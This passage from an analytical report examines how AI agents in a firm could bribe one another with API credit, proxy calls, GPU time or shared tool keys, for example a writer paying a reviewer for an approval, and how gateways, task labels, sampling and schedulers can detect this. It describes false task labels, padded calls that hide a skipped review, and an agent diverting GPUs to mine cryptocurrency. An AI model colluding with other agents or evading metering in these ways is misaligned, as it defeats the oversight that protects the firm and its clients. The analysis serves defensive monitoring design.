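The providers also restrict the resale of access. OpenAI forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys to or from a third party, and Anthropic forbids them from reselling its services without its approval. OpenRouter also forbids the resale of API access, but it expects customers to build its service into their own products. A firm could therefore sell market reports produced with OpenRouter, but it couldn't sell its clients raw access to the models. It is less clear whether an agent that answers other agents' questions for a fee is selling a product or reselling access.

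This does little to stop side payments within a firm. The six agents all use the firm's account, so the provider has one customer and no transfer between customers to object to. The firm decides how to divide the $3,000 among its agents and has to enforce the division itself.

The firm's own budget rules can matter more than the providers' expiry dates. A firm that buys and uses $3,000 of credit each month will rarely lose any to a one-year limit. But if it resets each agent's budget on the first of the month, unspent credit is worthless to the agent on the last day. Giving away $5 then costs the agent nothing, so k becomes extremely large. Letting agents carry over some of their unspent credit would give them a reason to keep it.

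### Passing on the value of credit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClawCoin* that API credit is tied to an account, so agents can't transfer quotas for inference (running a model) to each other, split a subscription between subtasks, or spend a balance with a different vendor.

API credit balances can't be transferred, and they usually pay for only one vendor's models. OpenRouter is a partial exception to the second limit, because one balance there pays for models from many vendors. An agent can still pass on the value of its credit by sharing its API key or by proxy use, in which it makes the calls itself and sends back the answers.

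Suppose the reviewer needs to analyse a long document for another task but doesn't have enough credit left. The writer runs the 100 calls above on its own key and puts the results in a folder that both agents can read. The writer has spent $14 and the reviewer has received work worth $14, so k is 1. For an approval that costs the reviewer $5, the writer needs to run only 36 of these calls, which cost $5.04.

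The value of k depends on how the answers are delivered. Delivery through a shared folder is practically free. If the writer's model has to read the answers and write them out again in a message, it uses another 300,000 input tokens and 300,000 output tokens. That adds $7.20, and k falls to 14/21.20, or 0.66. Giving the writer and the reviewer separate storage therefore makes proxy use more expensive, but it also slows honest cooperation.

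The recipient must also need the calls. If the reviewer has plenty of unused credit, another $14 of model calls saves it nothing and k is close to zero. This suggests giving generous budgets to agents that check others' work, and keeping the budgets of the agents they check close to what the work requires. The reviewer would then have more credit to give away, but the firm has less reason to worry about the reviewer paying the writer than about the writer paying the reviewer.

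Proxy use is hard to forbid because it is technically identical to delegation. When one agent asks another to summarise a file, the second agent spends its own credit for the first agent's benefit, and most groups of agents are set up to delegate work in this way.

### ClawCoin: a token that follows the price of compute

Li and colleagues want agents to be able to trade in something tied to the cost of running models. A stablecoin holds its value in dollars, but an agent with $14 can no longer pay for a $14 job if model prices rise. They propose a cryptocurrency called ClawCoin whose value rises and falls with those prices. It has four parts:

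1. **Index.** Software collects public prices for a set of models, takes the median across the vendors of each model, and combines these into a weighted average. It smooths the result and limits how far it can move in one update.
2. **Oracle.** A group of independent computers signs the index and publishes it on a blockchain. Programs there reject a value that is too old or has jumped too far.
3. **Vault.** Anyone can deposit a stablecoin such as USDC and receive ClawCoin at the current index value, or return ClawCoin and receive USDC.
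4. **Settlement.** When a job passes through several agents, a smart contract pays all of them in one transaction or none of them. It can also hold the budget in advance and refuse payments that exceed it.

An agent that holds 14 ClawCoin, each worth $1, can pay for a $14 job. If model prices rise by 25%, the job costs $17.50. Once the index reflects the increase, the agent's coins are also worth $17.50, so it can still pay. An agent with $14 of USDC can pay for only 80% of the job.

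The vault has to cover this increase. If it holds $120 of USDC against 100 coins worth $1 each, it has 20% more than it owes. After a 25% rise in the index, it owes $125 and can't pay everyone. Li and colleagues require a surplus, limit how many new coins the vault can issue and queue redemptions when reserves are low. They acknowledge that a fixed reserve can't absorb rising costs indefinitely, and in their test with sustained increases the vault had to suspend operations.

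The ClawCoin experiments used a system of software agents with six roles, including a planner, a coder and a verifier. The agents did the same jobs under three payment methods: USDC, USDC with a private price index for each agent, and ClawCoin. In a separate market of eight agents that ran for 500 rounds, an agent went bankrupt when it couldn't cover its expected costs for the next three rounds.

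| Result | USDC | USDC with private indexes | ClawCoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful workflows | 81.5% | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Agents solvent after 500 rounds | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Change in the median agent's funds | −18.7% | −9.4% | +6.8% |

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The prices came from a simulator, the blockchain was a local test network and every agent used the same model, GLM-4.7 Flash, through one shared connection. With eight agents, the advantage over private indexes is one more surviving agent. Also, only the ClawCoin agents had the all-or-nothing payments and the budget held in advance. A smart contract could bundle USDC payments in the same way, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from linking the coin to model prices.

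ClawCoin doesn't make API credit transferable either. It is a claim on a USDC reserve, so an agent that receives it still needs an account with a provider or another agent willing to make calls for it. For an overseer, it would be much like a stablecoin, with a public record of each transfer and the same controls on the wallet. Agents that already exchange favours by making API calls for each other would not need it.

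### What the market in resold access shows

People already trade access to models on a large scale despite the providers' terms. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through the seller's own keys or credits. These services don't document where the access comes from, and they accept customers in regions where the official provider won't sell. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Eleven of the services run on open-source software for managing and redistributing API keys, mainly OneAPI and a version derived from it.

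This is good evidence that access to models is fungible enough to sell to strangers. The buyers needed only a web address that worked with their existing software. Some paid more than the official price. One service charged 1.09 times OpenAI's price for GPT-4o-mini. Such premiums make sense for customers in China, Russia or Iran, where OpenAI's API isn't directly available.

Buyers often didn't get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address for one model at one service) by sending each a set of chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed to match the advertised model, and another three matched it only loosely. One service charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

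Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it scored about 37% on a medical exam through those services, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. They suspect that the sellers had reduced the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, which would save money. The price of an endpoint had no measurable relation to its loss of accuracy.

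The team audited only three of the 17 services, chosen partly for their popularity, between September and December 2025. On six endpoints whose models the team knew, fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of answers that involved none. The audit shows that access can circulate among people, but it doesn't show that agents are trading it.

An agent that accepts model calls as payment has the same problem as these buyers. The reviewer can't easily tell whether the text it receives from the writer came from an expensive model or a cheap one. If the reviewer expects to be cheated, it will discount the offer, which lowers k, unless the two deal often enough that the writer wants to keep the reviewer's trust. Tirole's advice to move supervisors between agents also helps here.

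A firm can also lose control of its credit in such a market. OpenRouter holds customers responsible for all charges on their keys, including unauthorised ones, so a firm would have to pay for whatever an outsider did with a key its agent gave away.

### A better model as payment

Credit lets an agent make more calls, but a firm may allow only some of its agents to use its strongest model. The programmer might have access to it while the reviewer has only a cheaper one. If the programmer runs the reviewer's hardest question on the stronger model, it may spend 50 cents on an answer that the reviewer couldn't buy with any amount of its own credit. The price of the call is then a poor measure of its value to the recipient, and k can be well above 1.

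Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a rough idea of what a better model can be worth. In December 2025 the company set up a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 employees. It interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, gave each agent $100 to spend and let the agents negotiate without human intervention.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the employees exchanged the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

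Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all 782 deals in the four runs to estimate how an agent's model affected prices. An Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05.

In the real run, employees averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that volume and the estimated gains, an agent that switched from Haiku to Opus would be about $13.80 better off over the whole market, which is more than the $5 the reviewer wants for an approval.

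There are several reasons not to treat this as a price for model access:

- The deals that took place weren't random. Anthropic notes that the estimate is too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.
- The estimates are imprecise. Working back from the published significance levels, the seller's gain could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30 cents to $5, and the buyer's from about 50 cents to $4.40.
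- Much of the gain comes at the other side's expense. If the seller and the buyer both have Opus, the two effects nearly cancel out and the price changes by only 23 cents.
- The figures cover haggling over used goods with a median price of $12. A better model might be worth far more to a programmer with a difficult bug, or nothing to an agent with a simple task.

The estimate also leaves out the number of deals. Including it would raise the estimate, because employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku in the mixed runs.

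The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs, and of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. So an overseer can't rely on complaints or satisfaction scores to show that some agents have been getting help from a better model. Recording which model answered each call is safer.

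### A metering procedure

An overseer who wants to know where the firm's credit goes needs four things in place.

1. **One key per agent.** Each agent gets its own key, so the overseer can attribute its spending and revoke its access separately.
2. **A gateway.** The gateway holds the provider's keys and issues its own to the agents. It records the agent, the model, the tokens and the cost of each call, and it limits each agent to the models on its list. The firm should block other routes to outside models, because the gateway can't count calls that bypass it.
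3. **A budget per key.** The gateway refuses calls once an agent has spent its allowance for the day or month.
4. **A task label on every call.** The label identifies the job that the call is for, such as drafting a particular client's report.

The first two steps deal with most key sharing. An agent that gives away its gateway key can't expose the provider's key, because the agent never had the provider's key. The gateway can also tie each key to the machine or container its agent runs in and refuse calls from anywhere else. The reviewer then can't use the writer's key from its own environment, so the writer can share its access only through proxy use.

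The budget limits how much an agent can give away. If the firm divides its $3,000 equally, each agent gets $500 a month. A writer that needs $400 for its own work has $100 to spare, which would pay for 20 approvals at $5 each. With a budget of $420, it could pay for only four, unless it spent less on its reports. In a busy month, a budget this tight will sometimes stop honest work, so the writer needs a quick way to ask for more.

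### Why a key alone misses proxy use

Suppose a report takes about $12 of model calls to draft and the writer drafts three to five a day, so it usually spends $36 to $60 a day. One day it drafts three reports and also runs the $14 job for the reviewer. The total on its key is $50, which is within the usual range, and no charge for the job appears on the reviewer's key.

A task label gives the overseer a figure to compare the spending with. What it reveals depends on how the writer labels the job:

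| Label on the $14 job | What the gateway shows |
|---|---|
| None | An invalid call, which the gateway rejects |
| The reviewer's task | A call for a task that the writer isn't assigned to, which the gateway can block or flag |
| The writer's own three reports | An average of $16.67 per report, compared with the usual $12 |

The last case is the hardest to detect because the label is false and the cost is the only sign of the payment. A smaller payment might go unnoticed. If the writer spent $5 on the reviewer's behalf, the average would rise to $13.67, and the cost of reports may easily vary by that much for legitimate reasons.

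Labels are more reliable if the system that assigns the work also issues them. The writer can then use only the labels for its current tasks, and each label expires when its task ends. The writer can still use a valid label for the wrong purpose, so a person or another model also has to read a sample of the calls.

The sample can be quite small. Suppose that the overseer reads 5% of calls at random and always recognises one that doesn't belong to its label. A payment of $5 takes 36 calls, so the chance of catching at least one is:

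1 − 0.95³⁶ = 84%

With a penalty of $10 on each side, a deal at k = 1 stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection is above 75%, so this deal fails. If the overseer reads only 1% of calls, a deal is possible. The writer runs 73 calls for the reviewer at a cost of $10.22, and the chance of detection is 52%. That amount is just above the $10.20 the reviewer needs to cover its cost and the expected penalty, and below the $14.80 the writer would be willing to pay.

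These figures probably overstate how well the overseer can tell, from reading a call, which agent it was made for. The writer and the reviewer work on the same reports, so a question asked for one may look natural coming from the other. The calculation also assumes that calls are of similar size. If one job could consist of two or three very large calls, a random sample would probably miss it, so the overseer should sample calls in proportion to their cost.

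Reading API calls also raises privacy questions, because a log of prompts contains whatever the clients' documents contain. A firm that keeps such a log has to protect it at least as well as the documents. It could, for example, delete the text after a few weeks and keep the labels and costs for a year.

The overseer can also use the same log to look for the bought decision instead of the payment. If a proper review takes about $3 of model calls, an approval that follows 10 cents of calls probably didn't involve a review. This check works even if the writer paid in resources that the gateway doesn't record, and it lets the firm cancel the approval before the report goes out. The reviewer could make $3 of pointless calls to hide a skipped review, but it would be spending as much as an honest review costs.

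The gateway covers only the firm's own agents. If the writer does a job for another company's agent, the gateway records the writer's calls but not what the other agent did in return. The gateway also doesn't record calls to models that the firm runs on its own eight GPUs, unless the firm routes those calls through it.

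## Metering compute time and tracing who benefits from it

An agent uses the firm's own eight GPUs by submitting a job, which is a program that needs some number of GPUs for some length of time. Software called a scheduler decides when and where each job runs. The usual unit of compute time is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Eight GPUs provide 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours in a 30-day month.

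### What one agent can give another

An agent with access to GPUs can help another agent in four ways, and each leaves a different trace in the scheduler.

| What the agent gives | What the recipient gains | What the scheduler records |
|---|---|---|
| Part of its quota | Hours for any job it likes | A change to both agents' limits |
| Its place in the queue | An earlier start | A job that its owner held back |
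| Access to a running machine | Immediate use of a GPU | One long job under the giver's name |
| A job run on request | The finished result | An ordinary job under the giver's name |

Only the quota change looks like a transfer in the records. It is also the easiest to prevent, because schedulers normally let only administrators change quotas, and the firm can withhold those rights from all agents.

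A place in the queue can be valuable even though no GPU-hours change hands, but only when other jobs are waiting. If the writer's next job would occupy all eight GPUs for six hours, holding it back lets the reviewer's job start six hours sooner.

Agents can also turn GPU time into money. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba's ROME agent diverted GPU capacity from training to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that can do this can pay recipients that have no GPU jobs to run, because nearly any agent could use cryptocurrency.

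### Why GPU-hours are only partly fungible

A GPU-hour is useful only if the recipient's job can run on that GPU at that time. The most obvious limit is memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it doesn't fit on one Nvidia H100, which has 80 GB. An hour on a single H100 is therefore no use to an agent that wants to run this model, unless the agent can also get an hour on a second one at the same time, with a fast enough link between them. The GPU's location matters too, for example when a client's contract requires its data to stay in one country.

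Prices reflect these differences. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from a little-known publisher, lists three rates for the same chip on the same day in April, depending on the network, the type of host machine and the included services. Prices also vary with contract length, as in *NVIDIA® H100 80GB SXM IB with NVLink*, a price list from the provider Valdi. Sellers advertise higher prices than buyers pay, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which compared the two in mid-October.

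| One hour on an H100 | Price |
|---|---|
| CCIR, highest grade of network and host | $6.52 |
| CCIR, middle grade | $3.59 |
| CCIR, lowest grade | $2.69 |
| Valdi, on demand | $3.68 |
| Valdi, three-year contract | $2.99 |
| EconoTimes, median of 36 advertised rates | $3.53 |
| EconoTimes, index of completed deals | $2.74 |

The most important difference between GPU-hours and money is that nobody can save an unused GPU-hour for later. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, cites electricity as a precedent in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), because buyers can't store large quantities of electricity either. GPU time is therefore a poor store of value, and an agent can't accumulate it as it could stablecoins.

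Most of these obstacles are much smaller inside a firm. If the eight GPUs are the same model in the same machine, the chip, the network and the location are identical for all six agents, and only the timing and the recipient's need for a GPU still matter. So market prices make it look harder than it is for agents on one cluster to pay each other in GPU time.

### Price indices and futures in late 2026

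By the end of 2026, several companies were publishing regular prices for GPU time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average for each of three chips, combining prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with its own surveys of contract prices. In December, S&P Global Energy introduced 16 daily prices for on-demand and interruptible service (which the provider can cut off) on four Nvidia chips. Each type of service on each chip has one price in dollars per GPU-hour and another in dollars per million output tokens.

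Even with published prices, an hour on one chip isn't worth a fixed number of hours on another. According to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. By those figures, an hour on an H200 was worth 1.9 times as many H100-hours as in January. Even the prices of closely related chips can move in opposite directions within a week. In the last week of November, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An overseer with several types of GPU should therefore convert hours to dollars before comparing agents.

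Futures would let companies fix a price for GPU time months ahead. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced that on 5 October it would launch two contracts for a month's GPU rent, one for an H100 and one for a B200. At $2.74 an hour, a 30-day month on an H100 comes to about $1,973. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that ICE and Architect were developing rival contracts based on different price benchmarks.

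The CFTC's preliminary view in August was that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough for a futures market. Companies negotiate most prices in private, and large suppliers might be able to influence an index. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. CME didn't get approval in time for its October date, as Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The CFTC received more than 100 comments (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*) and then decided to extend its review by at least another 60 days. That pushed US trading to early 2027 at the earliest, according to a Financial Times report that the Taiwanese news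 site 聯合新聞網 relayed in *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*.

Europe moved sooner, with Compute Desk (2026) announcing on 3 December what it called the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue, for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. They settle in cash, so one side pays the other according to how the index has moved, and nobody delivers GPU time. Only professional members of the venue can trade them. The contracts standardise the price of GPU time but don't make GPU hours more interchangeable or give agents a new way to pay each other. Overseers can still use the indices to put a dollar value on the time their agents use.

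### How schedulers count and limit use

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that many research clusters use. For each job, its accounting database can store the user, the account, the resources allocated, the start and end times, and whether it succeeded. An "account" in Slurm is a group of users who share a budget, such as a project team. The firm should make each agent a separate user, for the same reason it gives each one its own API key.

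Two of Slurm's default settings can mislead someone who oversees GPUs. The database doesn't track GPUs until an administrator adds them to the list of tracked resources. Slurm also charges jobs by the number of CPUs they occupy until an administrator sets other weights, so a job with one CPU and eight GPUs is charged the same as a job with one CPU and no GPUs.

Slurm counts how long a job holds a GPU, including time when the GPU is idle. If a job holds a GPU for ten hours but uses it for only one, Slurm records ten GPU-hours. Separate monitoring software can measure how busy the GPU was.

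An administrator can use Slurm to cap how many GPUs an agent holds at once, how long each job runs and how many GPU-minutes the agent uses in total. Slurm applies these caps only if the administrator has turned on enforcement. By default, it also counts past use less over time, with a half-life of seven days, so the agent gradually regains part of its total allowance. For a strict monthly budget, the administrator has to turn off this decay and have Slurm reset the count each month.

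When several jobs are waiting, Slurm can give priority to agents that have used less than their share. In the older of its two methods, each agent has a fair-share factor:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is the agent's fraction of recent use and S is the fraction it is entitled to. With six equal agents, S is 1/6, and an agent that has used exactly its share has a factor of 0.5. Suppose that the writer also runs the reviewer's jobs, so that its use doubles to 1/3 of the total. Its factor falls to 0.25 and its own jobs wait longer. The reviewer, which has used nothing, has a factor of 1 and goes ahead of the others. (The newer method ranks agents by S/U, with a similar effect.)

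Under fair share, the writer therefore waits longer for compute after doing favours, but only when there is a queue. This effect fades along with the record of past use.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, divides a cluster into separate workspaces called namespaces. A resource quota caps how many GPUs the programs in a namespace can request at once, and Kubernetes rejects any new program that would exceed the cap. Lowering the quota doesn't affect programs that are already running.

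A Kubernetes quota limits how many GPUs an agent can use at once, but not for how long. An agent with a quota of two GPUs can use 1,440 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Kubernetes also doesn't keep a long-term record of GPU-hours, so the firm needs separate metering software to know how much each agent has used.

### The account that ran a job and the agent that gained from it

A scheduler records which account ran a job. It has no way of recording which agent gained from the result.

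Suppose the reviewer wants to test a fact-checking model on two years of old reports but has no GPU quota. The writer runs the test for it on two GPUs for three hours and saves the results where the reviewer can read them. Slurm records a successful job of six GPU-hours by the writer. The record would look the same if the writer had been testing its own drafts. As with proxy use of API credit, the count is correct, but it shows no use by the reviewer.

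Stricter metering can't show who benefits from a job, because that depends on what happens after the job ends. A job may also have several beneficiaries. When the data analyst cleans a dataset, the writer, the researcher and the reviewer may all use it, and the firm wants them to. The overseer mainly needs to know whether the job served a task that the principal had assigned.

There are fewer GPU jobs than API calls, so a person or another model can check every job, whereas the overseer has to rely on a sample of API calls. If 35% of the cluster's hours are idle, the agents use the other 3,744. At an average of four GPU-hours per job, that makes 936 jobs a month, or about 31 a day. However, each check takes longer, because a prompt is readable text, while a job may consist of unfamiliar code and a large file of numbers.

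### Ways to identify the beneficiary

The firm can require each job to declare its purpose. Slurm has a field for this, called a workload characterisation key, and an administrator can stop agents from using keys they aren't entitled to. In Kubernetes, the firm can reject any program that lacks a purpose label. If the system that assigns tasks also issues the keys, routine jobs aren't delayed.

Unplanned jobs take longer to start because someone has to approve a new purpose. If an agent requests two GPUs at 8 p.m. and nobody approves the job until 9 a.m., the wait may waste 26 GPU-hours. The firm could let small unplanned jobs start immediately and review them the next day. A declared purpose, like a task label on an API call, can be false, so the overseer still has to check what jobs produce.

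**Outputs tied to tasks.** Each job saves its results in a folder that belongs to the declared task, and only agents assigned to that task can open it. In the example, the reviewer would have to request access to the results of the fact-checking test, and the overseer would see from the request who wanted them.

This also blocks honest reuse. If the researcher could save a day's work by using the analyst's cleaned data, it has to ask first, and the firm will get many such requests if its tasks overlap. The measure is weakest for the writer and the reviewer, the pair that matters most, because they work on the same reports and need access to the same folders. It also doesn't stop agents from giving each other places in the queue, because that produces no file. For that, the overseer can look for agents that repeatedly hold back their own jobs just before a particular agent's jobs start.

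**Expected and actual use.** The overseer estimates how many GPU-hours each type of job should take and investigates jobs that take far more. This adds no delay, but it can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 4 of the 936 jobs are side payments, that half of these trigger an investigation, and that 5% of honest jobs do too. The overseer gets about 49 alarms a month, of which 2 are genuine. At ten minutes each, they take about eight hours to investigate.

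Combining measures can raise the share of alarms that are genuine. Suppose the overseer investigates a job that exceeds the limit only if an agent from outside the task has also tried to open the results, and that this happens with 5% of the honest jobs that exceed the limit. If it also happens with both side payments, the overseer gets four or five alarms a month, two of them genuine. But the overseer misses any side payment between agents on the same task. For agents that check each other's work, it may be better to investigate every job that exceeds the limit, despite the extra false alarms.

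### What idle hours do to k

If 35% of the firm's 5,760 monthly GPU-hours are idle, 2,016 hours can be given away at almost no cost to the giver. If the GPUs are H100s, those hours are worth about $5,500 at the October price for completed deals, more than the firm's monthly API credit and its wallet combined.

The reviewer can use far fewer hours than that. Suppose it has 40 GPU-hours of useful work a month, each worth $2 to it, and no GPUs of its own. If giving up an idle hour costs the writer 10 cents, the transfer efficiency, k, is 20, as in the programmer's loan to the analyst. The writer can then buy a $5 approval with 2.5 hours, or 16 approvals with 40 hours.

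The firm can change k by reclaiming idle hours or by pricing them. If it reclaims them, the scheduler offers every idle GPU to any agent with a job waiting. The reviewer can then run its own jobs for free, so the writer's help only saves it a short wait, worth perhaps 20 cents an hour.

If the firm prices GPU time, each agent pays for its hours out of a budget it could spend on other things. At $1 an hour, a free hour from the writer saves the reviewer $1 it would otherwise have paid and costs the writer $1.10. At $3 an hour, the reviewer wouldn't buy any time, so a free hour is again worth $2 to the reviewer but costs the writer $3.10.

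The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance of detection and a $10 penalty on each side, so the reviewer wants $10 for each approval and the writer will pay at most $15.

| Rule for idle hours | k | Approvals a month, no detection | Approvals a month, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its own GPUs, and unused hours lapse | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Any agent can use idle GPUs free | 2 | 1 | 0 |
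| Any agent can buy time at $1 an hour | 0.91 | 8 | 4 |
| Any agent can buy time at $3 an hour | 0.65 | 16 | 0 |

Reclaiming works well here even though k stays at 2, because the reviewer soon runs out of things it needs. Forty hours at 20 cents each come to $8, enough for one approval. Pricing makes GPU time behave like money, with k below 1, so the deal depends on the penalty and the chance of detection. Without either, a price of $3 prevents none of the 16 approvals, although the writer would need a budget of $120 to pay for them all.

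Pricing can also leave GPUs idle, a problem that reclaiming avoids. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the reviewer won't use it to run a test that is worth $2 an hour to it. A sensible policy would let agents use idle GPUs for free and charge for time only when jobs are queuing.

The firm can reclaim hours safely only if it can return a GPU to its usual owner when the owner needs it. Slurm can stop or restart low-priority jobs to free the GPU. Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, lets groups lend each other unused quota and take it back. An interrupted job loses the work done since its last save, so a job that saves every hour loses half an hour on average.

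Reclaiming also misses GPUs that an agent is holding but not using, since the scheduler counts them as busy. If these make up half of the 2,016 idle hours, agents still control 1,008 hours that they could pass on. The firm can end jobs whose GPUs have been inactive for, say, 30 minutes, but this will sometimes stop a legitimate job that is loading a large dataset.

The firm could instead rent its spare time to outsiders. Demand seems strong. Nvidia said in November that the computing capacity it supplies to cloud companies was fully in use, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*), though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. The firm would probably get less than the $5,500, because its idle hours come in short and unpredictable gaps. It would also have to let strangers run programs on machines that hold its clients' data.

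## Granting and withdrawing access to tools

Agents operate email, databases, code repositories and other software through connectors, and a firm usually gives each agent only some of them. An agent can share its access to a tool in three ways:

- It can hand over a credential, such as a password or a key.
- It can pass on a narrower permission derived from its own, such as permission to read files but not change them.
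- It can use the tool itself on the other agent's behalf, as in proxy use of API credit.

An agent that gives another agent access to a tool usually keeps as much access as it had before, unless the two then share a limit on requests.

### What access is worth

Suppose the reviewer in the six-agent firm needs to know, for another task, how the firm calculates market shares. The code is in a repository that the writer can read but the reviewer can't. Without access, the reviewer would spend $8 on model calls to work out the method from old reports. If sharing access costs the writer 10 cents, k is 80.

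For most other agents, k is zero. The programmer already has access, and the purchaser has no use for the code. The reviewer would also struggle to trade the access for something else. Tool access is therefore a poor general currency, but to an agent that needs it, it can be worth more than the reviewer's $5 price for an approval.

The writer also can't offer more than $8 worth of access, because a second hour adds almost nothing once the reviewer has read the code. With a $10 penalty on each side, the reviewer needs more than $8 once the chance of detection exceeds 30%, so the deal fails. For a deal in money, the limit was 75%.

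### Copied keys

The simplest way to share access is to copy a key. A key usually permits everything its owner can do, so a writer that means only to let the reviewer read the code may also let the reviewer change or delete it. The repository's log records the reviewer's requests as the writer's. Cancelling the key ends the sharing at once but, as with API keys, also locks out the writer.

Agents can often get keys easily. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that leaks of keys, passwords and other credentials on the code-hosting site GitHub have grown by 152% since 2021, while the number of developers has grown by 98%. GitGuardian found 28.6 million new credentials in public code in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

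Many of the connectors that agents use follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools and data. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files. One reason, GitGuardian notes, is that the documentation for these connectors often recommends putting them there. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* reports that 8.8% of the credentials, or about 2,100, still worked when GitGuardian found them.

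GitGuardian's figures on exposed credentials show that owners are slow to cancel keys. When the company retested credentials from 2022 in January 2026, more than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, so it has an interest in large numbers, and its figures don't measure deals between agents. Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that somebody will eventually notice a shared key and cancel it.

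In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Trend Micro suggests using a temporary OAuth token and keeping it in a secure store, which makes the token harder to leak and easier to trace.

### Scopes and expiry times

OAuth is a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token (unrelated to the tokens that models read and write), which the program sends to the tool with each request. The token's scope lists what its holder may do, such as read a repository but not write to it. The token usually expires after minutes or hours.

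The tool can log which program received the token, the token's scope and the contents of each request. But most access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. If the writer gives its token to the reviewer, the log records the reviewer's requests as the writer's.

How quickly an overseer can withdraw a token depends on how the tool checks it. Some tools check the token with the authorization server at every request, so they reject it as soon as the overseer cancels it. Others rely on a signed expiry time inside the token. If the overseer cancels a one-hour token of this type after ten minutes, the token can keep working for another 50 minutes. The overseer also has to cancel any refresh token, because the program can use it to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

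### How MCP handles permission

MCP uses OAuth for tools that agents reach over the web. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released in July. A typical connection works like this:

1. The agent's software calls a tool without a token. The MCP server, which is the program that provides the tool, refuses the call and replies with the location of its authorization details and, usually, the scope that the call needs.
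2. The software sends the user to the authorization server, where the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that MCP server.
4. The software sends the token with every call, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for it.
5. If a later call needs a wider scope, the MCP server refuses it and names the missing scope. The software can then apply for a new token.

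The check in step 4 stops an agent from using its repository token to send email, but it doesn't stop a second agent from using the same token in the repository. The second agent's requests would appear legitimate to the server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns of requests made with stolen tokens.

In step 5, the software requests its old scopes as well as the new one, so permissions accumulate. An agent that needed to change one file on Monday may still be able to change files on Friday, which gives it more access to share. The firm can avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow token.

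The July version made tool calls easier to meter. Web requests must now name the tool in a header, so a gateway can count and block calls without reading their contents, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The header doesn't show how much a call does. One call might read a single file and another a whole folder, so the gateway should also record the details of each call.

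Authorization is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the agent's own machine normally take their credentials from that machine's settings. Other agents on the machine may be able to read those credentials, and a web gateway doesn't record calls to these tools. The firm should therefore run any tool it wants to meter as a remote server and give each agent a separate environment.

The July version also removed sessions. If an MCP server has to store something between calls, such as a half-finished workflow, it gives the agent an identifier to send back. This identifier can become a bearer credential. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating an identifier as proof of identity and recommends tying each one to the user who received it. Tying identifiers to users doesn't separate six agents that log in as the same user, which is another reason to give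 each agent its own login.

Since June 2026, companies have also been able to manage MCP access through their identity provider, the system that controls staff logins, according to DEV Community's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). An overseer could remove an agent from the identity provider to stop it from getting new tokens, although its existing tokens might work until they expire.

### Exchanging one token for another

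Instead of sharing a token, the writer can let the reviewer have one of its own. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a program can trade one token for another, often with a narrower scope. For the repository, the exchange has four steps:

1. The firm's gateway sends the authorization server the writer's token, the reviewer's token, the name of the repository and the scope it wants.
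2. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the reviewer may act for the writer.
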